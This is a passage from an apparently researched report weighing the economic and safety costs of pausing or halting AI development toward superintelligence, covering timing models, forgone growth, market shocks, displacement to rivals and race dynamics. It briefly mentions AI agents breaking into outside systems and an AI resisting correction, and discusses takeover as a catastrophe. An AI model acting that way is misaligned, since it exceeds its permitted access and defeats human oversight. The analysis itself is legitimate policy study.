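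A commenter on LessWrong objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such advances are without superintelligence, although he admits they could change the best date considerably. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considered another reason to pause as late as possible.

His reply identifies a real advantage of graded regimes, which would let medical researchers use general-purpose models better than today's, while a full halt would limit them to existing models and whatever specialised systems the council exempted. How many lives this would save depends on how much medical progress needs stronger general-purpose AI. If specialised systems are enough for most of it, a halt with a broad medical exemption would save almost as many lives as a graded regime that delayed superintelligence for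 equally long. If new treatments depend on AI that can plan and run whole research programmes, the difference would be much larger.

### Objections to the calculation

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was dismayed that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about extinction, had written a paper in favour of moving fast towards superintelligence. He objects that the paper leaves out future generations, and he accuses Bostrom of making a reckless case while leaving himself room to say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. He also worries that policymakers will take the conclusions literally.

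Bostrom answered a similar charge in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but it might be part of a more plausible view, so its implications were worth knowing. He agreed that people would probably quote the paper without its qualifications. Another participant replied that the paper invites this by often stating its conclusions without repeating the assumption they rest on. For example, it calls the surgery comparison appropriate without adding that qualification.

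Another objection is that the model leaves out what existing people want. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom responds that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He accepts that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis.

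Even a weak wish of that kind could justify many more years of waiting, because near the best date a longer delay reduces existing people's life expectancy fairly little. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for future generations, the wait in the main example, with Bostrom's original death rate, could rise from 9.4 to about 19.6 years. The risk would then fall from 19% to 6%, by the present author's calculation. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity as a whole might reasonably accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

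It is less clear how much people care about later generations. One defender of Bostrom's approach cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. But people who don't see extinction as uniquely bad could still refuse to risk it for a longer life.

Other critics object to how the model adds up lives. Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction could instead stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter replied that the simplest model would then justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. This is a reason to reject the killing, but it does less to justify launching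 a system that its developer knows will probably kill everyone.

Average life expectancy also does not show who gets the extra years. If only one person in ten received the treatments and everyone else lived an ordinary lifespan, the best wait in the main example would be 11.5 years, only about two years longer than before. The nine in ten who gained nothing would still face a 15% risk of death at launch. The present author also calculated these figures. The case for an early launch therefore seems to need a credible promise that nearly everyone will get the treatments.

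In the model, death is also the worst possible result. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of misalignment. Some commenters drew the opposite conclusion, because survivors might live under permanent servitude or worse. Catastrophe as defined here includes an irreversible loss of control, so his limits on extinction risk cannot simply be applied to it.

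Häggström's last objection is that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom does not discuss this. Bostrom said in the LessWrong discussion that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision, and that the same analysis is useful whoever decides about AI. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a patient can refuse surgery, whereas nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. People who would die during a halt have not agreed to it either, although they would face much the same chance of dying as they do now.

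## Forgone economic growth

A halt would also give up any income growth that more capable AI could bring. To weigh income against extinction, economists start from what people will pay to lower their own risk of death. On that basis, American government agencies value an average life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's annual consumption.

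### How long to run a risky technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how long people should keep using an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. In his model, the AI raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries an extinction risk of δ each year. After *T* years, consumption per person has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀*e*^(*gT*), and the chance that everyone is still alive is *e*^(−δ*T*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors then consume the same amount every year.

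Let *u*(*c*) be the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consuming *c* in a year, with death counted as zero. Another year of AI brings a probability δ of losing *u*(*c*). It also raises consumption by *gc*, and each extra unit adds *u*′(*c*) to wellbeing. The extra year is worth the risk as long as

δ × *u*(*c*) < *gc* × *u*′(*c*).

Dividing both sides by δ*c* × *u*′(*c*) leaves *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)) on the left, which is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. People should therefore run the AI until a year of life is worth *g*/δ years of consumption. With 30% growth and a 1% annual risk, this ratio is 30. Jones's example has 10% growth and a 1% risk, which gives 10. If the risk is 2%, the ratio falls to 5, and people should never switch the AI on because a year of life is already worth six years of consumption.

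A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How quickly this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, without limit, but when γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and an average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum. The table shows how long people should run the AI and what total risk of extinction they should accept. The results for 30% growth come from putting that figure into Jones's formula.

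| γ | Time at 10% growth | Risk accepted | Time at 30% growth | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% | 80 years | 55% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 5 years | 4.8% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2.4% | 2.6 years | 2.5% |

In the 10% case with γ at 1, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, they accept further risk only until consumption has risen by 57%. When γ is above 1, even tripling the growth rate hardly changes the risk they should accept, because they soon have most of the well-being that consumption can provide. Jones considers values of 1 or less unappealing because they would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited income. Most of the economic research he draws on uses higher values.

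The same reasoning implies that poorer people are more willing to gamble. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would want to run the AI even at a 2% annual risk. A worldwide halt would therefore be a greater sacrifice for poor countries than for rich ones, provided that the growth would have reached them.

### Why longer lives matter more than higher incomes

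Jones's second model is closer to the choice between developing AI and halting for good. People either adopt AI permanently, with a one-time risk of immediate extinction, or never adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, either growth rises to 10% a year or income immediately becomes infinite. The death rate may also fall by half, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

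The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case. Jones did not report the case of longer lives with ordinary 2% growth, so those figures are calculated from his equations.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income | Longer lives only | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 25% | 27% |

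Anyone with γ at 2 or 3 would accept less than a 10% risk of human extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, but about a 25% risk in exchange for a doubled lifespan. This is because there is a ceiling on how much extra income can improve wellbeing, while each extra year adds a whole year of life. Jones also notes that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units".

Each percentage in the table is also *c*\_halt in the break-even formula, the share of a good outcome's value that a permanent halt would give up. The earlier example used an invented value of 10%. With γ at 2, Jones's model gives 4.9% if AI only raises incomes and 29% if it also doubles lifespans. With the example's other invented figures unchanged, including risk reductions of 60% for the graded regime and 95% for the halt, the break-even probability of catastrophe is about 8% for higher incomes alone and 77% when lifespans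 also double. Higher incomes alone therefore make a fairly weak case against a halt.

Giving future generations more weight, through a lower discount rate, can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in this model. If AI brings infinite income but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, because more is at stake in the future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. The second result assumes that the alternative is never to adopt the AI. If a halt eventually ended, later generations would still get the longer lives, and concern for them would be a reason to wait until AI was safer.

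Jones's cutoffs apply only once further delay no longer lowers the risk. Until then, the question is how long to wait, as in Bostrom's model.

### A far more cautious planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter conclusion. They model a benevolent planner deciding whether to allow transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and γ is 1.5. The planner then allows AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

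Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that appear later, for instance because an AI with good goals resists correction when circumstances change. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, the planner would go ahead with transformative AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over. If the yearly danger kept rising as the economy grew, the planner would never go ahead. They conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would reject transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was "almost" completely safe.

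Their answer is also very sensitive to γ. When γ is 1, the planner accepts a risk of 45%, and when it is 2, only about 0.001%. But in their model γ determines both how fast extra money loses value and how much a year of life is worth today. The 0.28% figure implies that a year of life in their main case is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. At $40,000 of annual consumption per person, that would be $17 million. Using Jones's value of six and leaving everything else unchanged raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

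The strict result therefore comes mostly from valuing life much more than people seem to in decisions about their own safety. The higher value may still be right for extinction. Growiec and Prettner point out that humanity can recover from individual deaths by having children, so people may reasonably fear extinction more than an equal chance of dying themselves. Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and he notes that many people would not.

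In their model, growth reaches 30% only if AI takes over the main decisions in business and government, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. Their good outcome is an irreversible takeover by an AI that serves human interests. A graded regime that kept people in charge would avoid this takeover as well as the bad kind, so it would also give up much of the fastest growth. The difference in forgone growth between a graded regime and a halt would then be smaller than in the headline figures.

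### How much a reduction in risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans cut back on economic activity in response, and the country lost nearly 4% of its GDP. If they were willing to give up that much, a similar sacrifice might make sense for AI, which many experts think is at least as risky.

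The comparison is loose, as Jones says. The pandemic was short, and nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. The standard value of life supports an even larger figure. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5% to 10% of income a year.

How much to spend also depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% chance of extinction, which would come in ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones varied the assumptions over millions of simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because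 the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These figures all exclude future generations.

These results support heavy safety spending under a graded regime, but they also allow a comparison between a halt's added safety and the consumption it forgoes. In this report's first example, a halt leaves a 1% risk and a graded regime leaves 4%. Jones values the remaining life of an average American at about 180 years of consumption, so the halt's further three-point reduction in risk is worth about 5.4 years of consumption per person. Suppose the graded regime would allow 10% annual growth and the halt only 2%. If every dollar counts equally, the forgone consumption would exceed that value after about nine and a half years. With γ at 2, it would take about fifteen years, because extra dollars are worth less to people who are already getting richer.

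That calculation assumes 10% growth would begin immediately, which favours the graded regime. It also leaves out the benefit of longer lives, which would favour the graded regime much more. If only income is counted, a three-percentage-point reduction in risk could justify a halt of a decade or more, but not an indefinite one.

### What existing models already provide

A halt of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares propose would preserve some of AI's benefits, because people could keep using today's models. Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. Under a halt, they would keep saving that time, and other scientists could still start using the same tools.

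Better models might save scientists more time, but science might not speed up in proportion. In the survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% said it had shrunk. AI was helping them produce ideas faster than they could test them. A model that produced more ideas would add little until laboratories could run more experiments, though future AI might help them do that.

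Gains in the wider economy have been modest so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That figure reflects everything that affects productivity, not only AI. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), the economist Dean Baker had expected productivity growth slightly above 2%, which he called good but well below the pace of the 1990s technology boom.

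Those figures may understate what existing models can do. Growiec and Prettner cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies, which found that companies often have to reorganise their work before productivity rises. Much of the benefit of today's AI could therefore still arrive under a freeze. Growth in 2026 looks much closer to the 2% in Jones's world without AI than to the 10% in his world with it. Nearly all the growth that a halt would give up is forecast to come from models that do not yet exist.

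If those forecasts were right, the cost of a freeze would still grow each year. With growth at 10%, people would be about one and a half times as rich after five years as they would be with growth at 2%, and about five times as rich after twenty. In Gan's model too, customers lose far more from a freeze than from a delay.

### How much current growth depends on AI investment

Heavy spending on chips and data centres by AI companies and their suppliers has contributed far more to recent American growth than measured productivity has. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4%. The economy as a whole grew at a rate of 3.4%, according to the government's first estimate.

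Estimates of AI's contribution to US economic growth vary. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) cites a report from August that put it at around a third. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* reports an estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth.

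A halt would not reduce American output by that much, even if all the investment stopped. When a company buys a chip from abroad, GDP counts the purchase as investment but subtracts the import, because the chip was not made in the United States. The economist Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that spending on computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The main exception is the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs American workers and is not included in Chinn's figures for AI spending.

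AI investment has also taken workers and materials away from other uses. Baker writes that construction other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers. Computer prices fell for decades before the boom but rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Housing investment shrank by 3.3%. After a halt, some of the builders, electricity and money now used for AI could go into homes and other businesses, though not straight away.

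Investment in AI is a cost of getting its benefits, not a benefit in itself. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if no one later finds a good use for it. A halt would hurt the people who depend on that construction, but the lasting loss would be the services that future models would have provided.

### Who would bear a sudden stop

Share price falls on Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, gave some indication of who would lose. Companies that make chips and AI hardware lost more than $500 billion in value worldwide, according to an early count in *芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, fell by 11%. The South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix fell by 6.4%, and the country's main share index by 3.3%. In Europe, the chip-equipment maker ASML lost 6%, and Siemens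 Energy, which makes turbines for data centres, lost more than 8%.

The wider American market hardly moved. A fund that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 0.5%, while the chipmaker Nvidia fell 3.3%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were beginning to separate companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it.

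That day's fall in share prices is only a rough guide to the effects of a halt. OpenAI had just dropped its plan to sell shares to the public that year, which also worried investors, and the company leaders had called for slower development rather than a halt. The Chinese news site Caixin reported in *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) that analysts at the research firm Bernstein told investors not to worry too much, because a slowdown is not a pause and most demand for AI chips comes from running existing models.

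That reassurance would not apply to a full halt. In Larsen and Dean's example, an AI company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for customers. If a halt moved all the research compute to customers, the company could serve more than four times as much demand without buying more chips. Orders for new chips could fall sharply even while people used AI more than ever. The losses would begin with chipmakers, their suppliers, the workers who build data centres and the lenders who financed them. Because much of the hardware is imported, exporting countries such as South Korea would lose much of the business.

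American households would feel a halt mainly through the stock market. Baker calculates that total wages rose by only 0.6% over the past year after inflation, while consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter. He thinks richer households are spending part of their stock market gains. A crash would probably make them cut back, and the shops, restaurants and other businesses they use would lose income. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* that spending had already stalled in September, at the end of the quarter.

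A gradual slowdown would give companies time to finish data centres that could still serve customers, pay down debts and stop ordering equipment they no longer needed. Construction workers could move to housing as AI projects ended. But a slowdown would protect jobs better than share prices, which depend on what investors expect years ahead. An analyst at the investment bank Saxo told 第一财经 that investors had priced AI shares on the assumption that models would keep improving quickly. A credible plan to stop in three years could therefore cause much of the same fall in share prices as an immediate halt, on the day governments announced it. Developers would also have three more years to build more capable models, which would defeat the purpose of a halt if the danger were close.

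The financial shock is a serious cost, but it is small compared with a large difference in extinction risk. A loss of 4% of one year's GDP, as in the pandemic, would cost each American about $3,400. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that loss would justify an added risk of death of only about 0.03 percentage points. A recession several times worse would still be worth bearing if a halt lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point more than a graded regime would. The growth forgone over the following decades would be a much larger loss than the shock, as would the longer lives that future AI might make possible.

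## Development shifting to less cautious actors

A halt gives up growth and longer lives even if every developer obeys it. If only some developers stop, it may improve safety much less, because the others will keep building. Those who agree to stop are likely to be the more careful ones, so a partial halt could make catastrophe more likely. This displacement argument is the most common reply to calls for one company or country to stop alone.

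### When a partial halt raises the risk

Suppose a careful developer would build superintelligence first, with a probability *a* of catastrophe, and its success would end the danger for everyone. If it halts, a less careful rival gets there later. Let *b* be the risk if the rival had built it at the earlier date, and *d* the share of that risk that people manage to remove during the delay. The halt raises the total risk if

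*b*(1 − *d*) > *a*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *a* is 20%, *b* is 40% and *d* is one-eighth. The delay cuts the rival's risk from 40% to 35%, so the halt replaces a 20% risk with a later risk of 35%. For the halt to break even, the delay would have to halve the rival's risk.

This example assumes that the careful developer's success protects everyone from the rival. If the rival went ahead anyway and half its original danger remained, the risk without a halt would be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20, or 36%, and halting would no longer increase that risk.

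The argument also assumes that a developer's caution greatly reduces the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think it makes almost no difference. For someone who puts the risk at 95% with a careful developer and 99% with a rival, shifting development to the rival adds at most four percentage points, and a delay that cut the rival's risk by a twentieth would more than offset that.

If a treaty binds every country, no rival can take over development unless someone cheats. In the first example, if a secret project by the careless rival is the only remaining danger, the treaty raises the risk only if that project has more than a 57% chance of succeeding (0.20/0.35). People often use the displacement argument against treaties too. The blogger Scott Alexander satirises this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing that the United States and China pause together, and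 the other keeps objecting that China would race ahead.

It is also unclear which developers are careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may win the race. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though that count does not show how many could afford to train a frontier model. The current leaders also have a mixed record. Parrack lists incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, and reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity.

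### How far behind the followers are

Published estimates put the gap between leaders and followers at months rather than years. Many of these estimates track open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long these models took to match earlier scores by closed models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

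Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap was narrowing. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is close to the four-month average it cites from the research group Epoch AI. The gap is wider in some dangerous skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

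These figures compare only released models. The leading companies have stronger unreleased ones, so their true lead is probably longer. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If the leading companies stopped today, open-weight models about as capable as their released ones could be on computers around the world within a few months, and anyone with enough chips could train them further.

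Catching up with a leader that has halted can take longer than the gap suggests. The estimates of China's gap given earlier ranged from about six months to a year.

### How much followers depend on copying

Followers can learn from a leader's published research, train their models on its models' answers (a method called distillation), or steal its secrets. When the leader stops, they soon run out of new things to copy. Gan represents this in *Agreements Have a Clock* with a follower whose progress has two sources:

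follower's speed = its own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Copying provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. It closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. Gan took the six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81% from them, so the 81% is not a measurement of how much Chinese companies copy.

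Once the follower has caught up, it has to do all the remaining research itself. The present author calculates from Gan's equations that if the leader halted for good at the start of the takeoff period, the follower would reach the end of that period about 48 months later, compared with 18 months for the leader at full speed. A halt by the leader alone would therefore delay the technology by far more than the leader's six-month lead.

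The follower's own safety research determines how dangerous that later arrival is. Gan assumes this research is half as productive as the leader's. The table shows the worldwide probability of catastrophe under that assumption and under equal productivity. In every case, the follower races and the danger ends when the first country finishes the takeoff. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

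| Leader's choice | Follower half as productive at safety | Equally productive |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 78% |
| Permanent halt at the start | 63% | 16% |
| Cheapest "learn, then replay" policy | 25% | 15% |

In this model, a lone halt is safer than racing, even when the follower is less careful. But it is much more dangerous than staying ahead and developing carefully, as the displacement argument predicts. The halt removes about a fifth of the full-speed risk and the graded policy removes about two-thirds, so under the break-even formula the halt is worse however likely catastrophe is. If the follower is equally careful, the two policies are almost equally safe.

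The graded policy leaves a 25% risk here, rather than the 8% calculated earlier, because the follower keeps copying. The follower gets nearly two-fifths of the way through the takeoff before the leader finishes. The risk would be higher than 25% if the follower remained dangerous after the leader finished.

### Slower development also uses up a lead

One-sided slowdowns face the same objection as one-sided halts, to a lesser degree. If a country is six months ahead and halts while its rival keeps its usual pace, the lead lasts six months. If the country slows to half speed instead, the lead lasts a year, and at three-quarters speed it lasts two years. All three periods are longer if the rival learns by copying the leader, because a slower leader gives it less to copy.

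A cautious domestic rule can be counterproductive even without a halt, depending on when it slows development. Two of the AI Futures Project's proposals, a monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that researchers may use only older models, slow development mainly near the end of the takeoff. Gan finds that both make the leader's own AI safer but raise the worldwide risk if the follower races, because the follower can then catch up when both countries' systems are highly capable. Reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly and does not have this effect in Gan's model.

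Parrack thinks the United States can still slow down without falling behind, because its nine-to-one advantage in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese one's pace with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security.

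The remaining chips would also be valuable outside research. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would still have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI in the economy and the armed forces. Parrack adds that the research lead is "functionally illusory" while China can steal or copy American models, and that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. This might not slow development much, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

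Parrack considers three objections. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. American controls on selling advanced chips to China might fail. Or the United States might misjudge the race and let China pull ahead.

Pooling and failed export controls would both reduce the compute advantage the argument depends on. Parrack estimates that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so if the American laboratory had only 1.5 times its rival's compute, its research would be about 1.2 times as fast, which leaves little room to slow down. In Gan's model, a follower with equal compute catches a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Misjudgement is also hard to rule out, because each country sees only part of what the other is doing.

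The compute advantage would do little for the United States if it halted alone, because chips speed up research only while research continues. The United States could still run many more copies of its existing models than China could, but that would help less as Chinese models improved. Parrack's analysis therefore supports moderate slowing, in which the United States does enough research to stay level with China.

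### Whether rivals would slow down too

The discussion so far assumes that the rival races whatever the leader does, but a rival that also fears catastrophe might respond to restraint. Economists have modeled this choice in several ways, and their results depend heavily on what they assume each side wants.

The bleakest model, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone therefore loses security, and both countries cut safety work to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the definition, which subtracts nothing for the danger that AI poses to both countries.

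Including that danger changes the conclusion. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a growing chance of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. The outcome depends on the disaster rate, adjusted for how quickly the risk builds up during a race:

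- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain joint restraint, and each races.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, either joint racing or joint restraint can last.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint can last but a permanent race cannot.

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

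In the middle range, both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down if its rival always races. In one example, a leader that tries this earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. Outside evaluators working within each company could help rivals notice sooner.

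This model's conclusions depend on both firms recognising the danger. A government that thinks the risk is small will behave as it would in the first case, however large the risk is. Since the American and Chinese governments both rejected the September call for pacing, restraint by one country might not yet persuade the other to hold back.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, more competitors shift the industry's spending towards speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect the AI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, the model also implies that rivals should slow down if one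 firm credibly commits to going slower. That is evidence against the view that rivals would simply take the place of a firm that slows down, though the firm would need a way to make its commitment believable.

Gan finds a weaker response from rivals in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three equally careful laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each puts half its compute into capability research, and the total risk is 75%. If one nearly halts this research, cutting it to 0.06% of its compute, the others reduce theirs only to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three cut to 0.06%. One laboratory's near-halt therefore achieves 27% of the risk reduction from a rule that binds all three.

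A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, whereas a joint decision-maker would accept it for 0.0025, mainly because the prize rewards a laboratory for getting ahead of the others. Rivals might even speed up slightly in response to a small slowdown if the prize is less than three times what each laboratory would keep anyway. In Gan's model, the shift of development to rivals limits the benefit of a lone halt but doesn't make it harmful, because the laboratories are equally careful.

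The same reasoning suggests that voluntary safety agreements will not slow the race. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, such audits can make each company safer but do not change its reasons for racing.

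### The dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, people who mostly agreed that AI was dangerous began quarrelling publicly over these questions. Alexander started the quarrel with *Against SURA*, posted on LessWrong. SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") is his name for the view that companies, their employees and countries that take the danger seriously should stop at once, whether or not anyone else does. He objected that its supporters had "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

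*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alexander's argument against the most safety-minded AI companies stopping now. Alexander supports a global pause, his Plan A, but does not expect it to happen. His fallback, Plan C, is for these companies to stay ahead, use their lead to work on alignment, and release their AI only just before less careful rivals would overtake them. He argues that if they stopped now, humanity would lose this fallback in exchange for a slightly better chance of Plan A, or perhaps a worse one.

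Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He points out that monitoring and delays cost money, so a company can afford them only while it has a lead and some market power. He also thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. If he is right, a company that paused alone now would use up its lead before it was most useful.

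In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving defends a version in which one leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. Its staff move to alignment research and products instead of losing their jobs. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on terms with everyone else, and invites others to help strengthen it. If they do not join, it resumes training.

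Being able to resume development limits the harm a failed pause can do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a one-month pause adds one percentage point of risk if rivals ignore it and removes twenty if they join. The pause is worth trying if the chance that they join is above about 5%. If a six-month pause added ten points when rivals ignored it and still removed twenty when they joined, that chance would have to be above one in three. A short conditional pause can therefore make sense even for someone who accepts the displacement argument.

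Alexander suggested that companies would agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an unconditional one. Irving admits that this is doubtful, because a company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Rivals who expect the company to resume soon may also decide to wait.

Other critics doubted that anyone could be trusted to judge which developers are careful. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to saying that we are the good guys and should therefore accelerate. He thought it had the same practical effect as openly nationalist calls to win the race. Every company and country can believe this about itself, but the argument justifies continuing only if a developer really is safer than whoever would replace it.

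Mowshowitz considers the need for a fallback Alexander's strongest point, but he tentatively expects reasonable calls to stop to improve even Plan C's chances. In a later reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander repeated that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause that the most safety-minded companies worked out among themselves. Alexander and Irving therefore agree that a shared pause would be better than racing, but disagree about whether one company should stop first to start it.

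## The cost of enforcing a halt

A shared halt prevents development from moving to rivals only if each country can tell whether the others have stopped. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 sets out in detail how governments might check this. Its Executive Council would begin with the United States and China as members, and a technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, but the draft is specific enough to show what governments, companies and researchers would have to give up.

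### What the draft agreement would require

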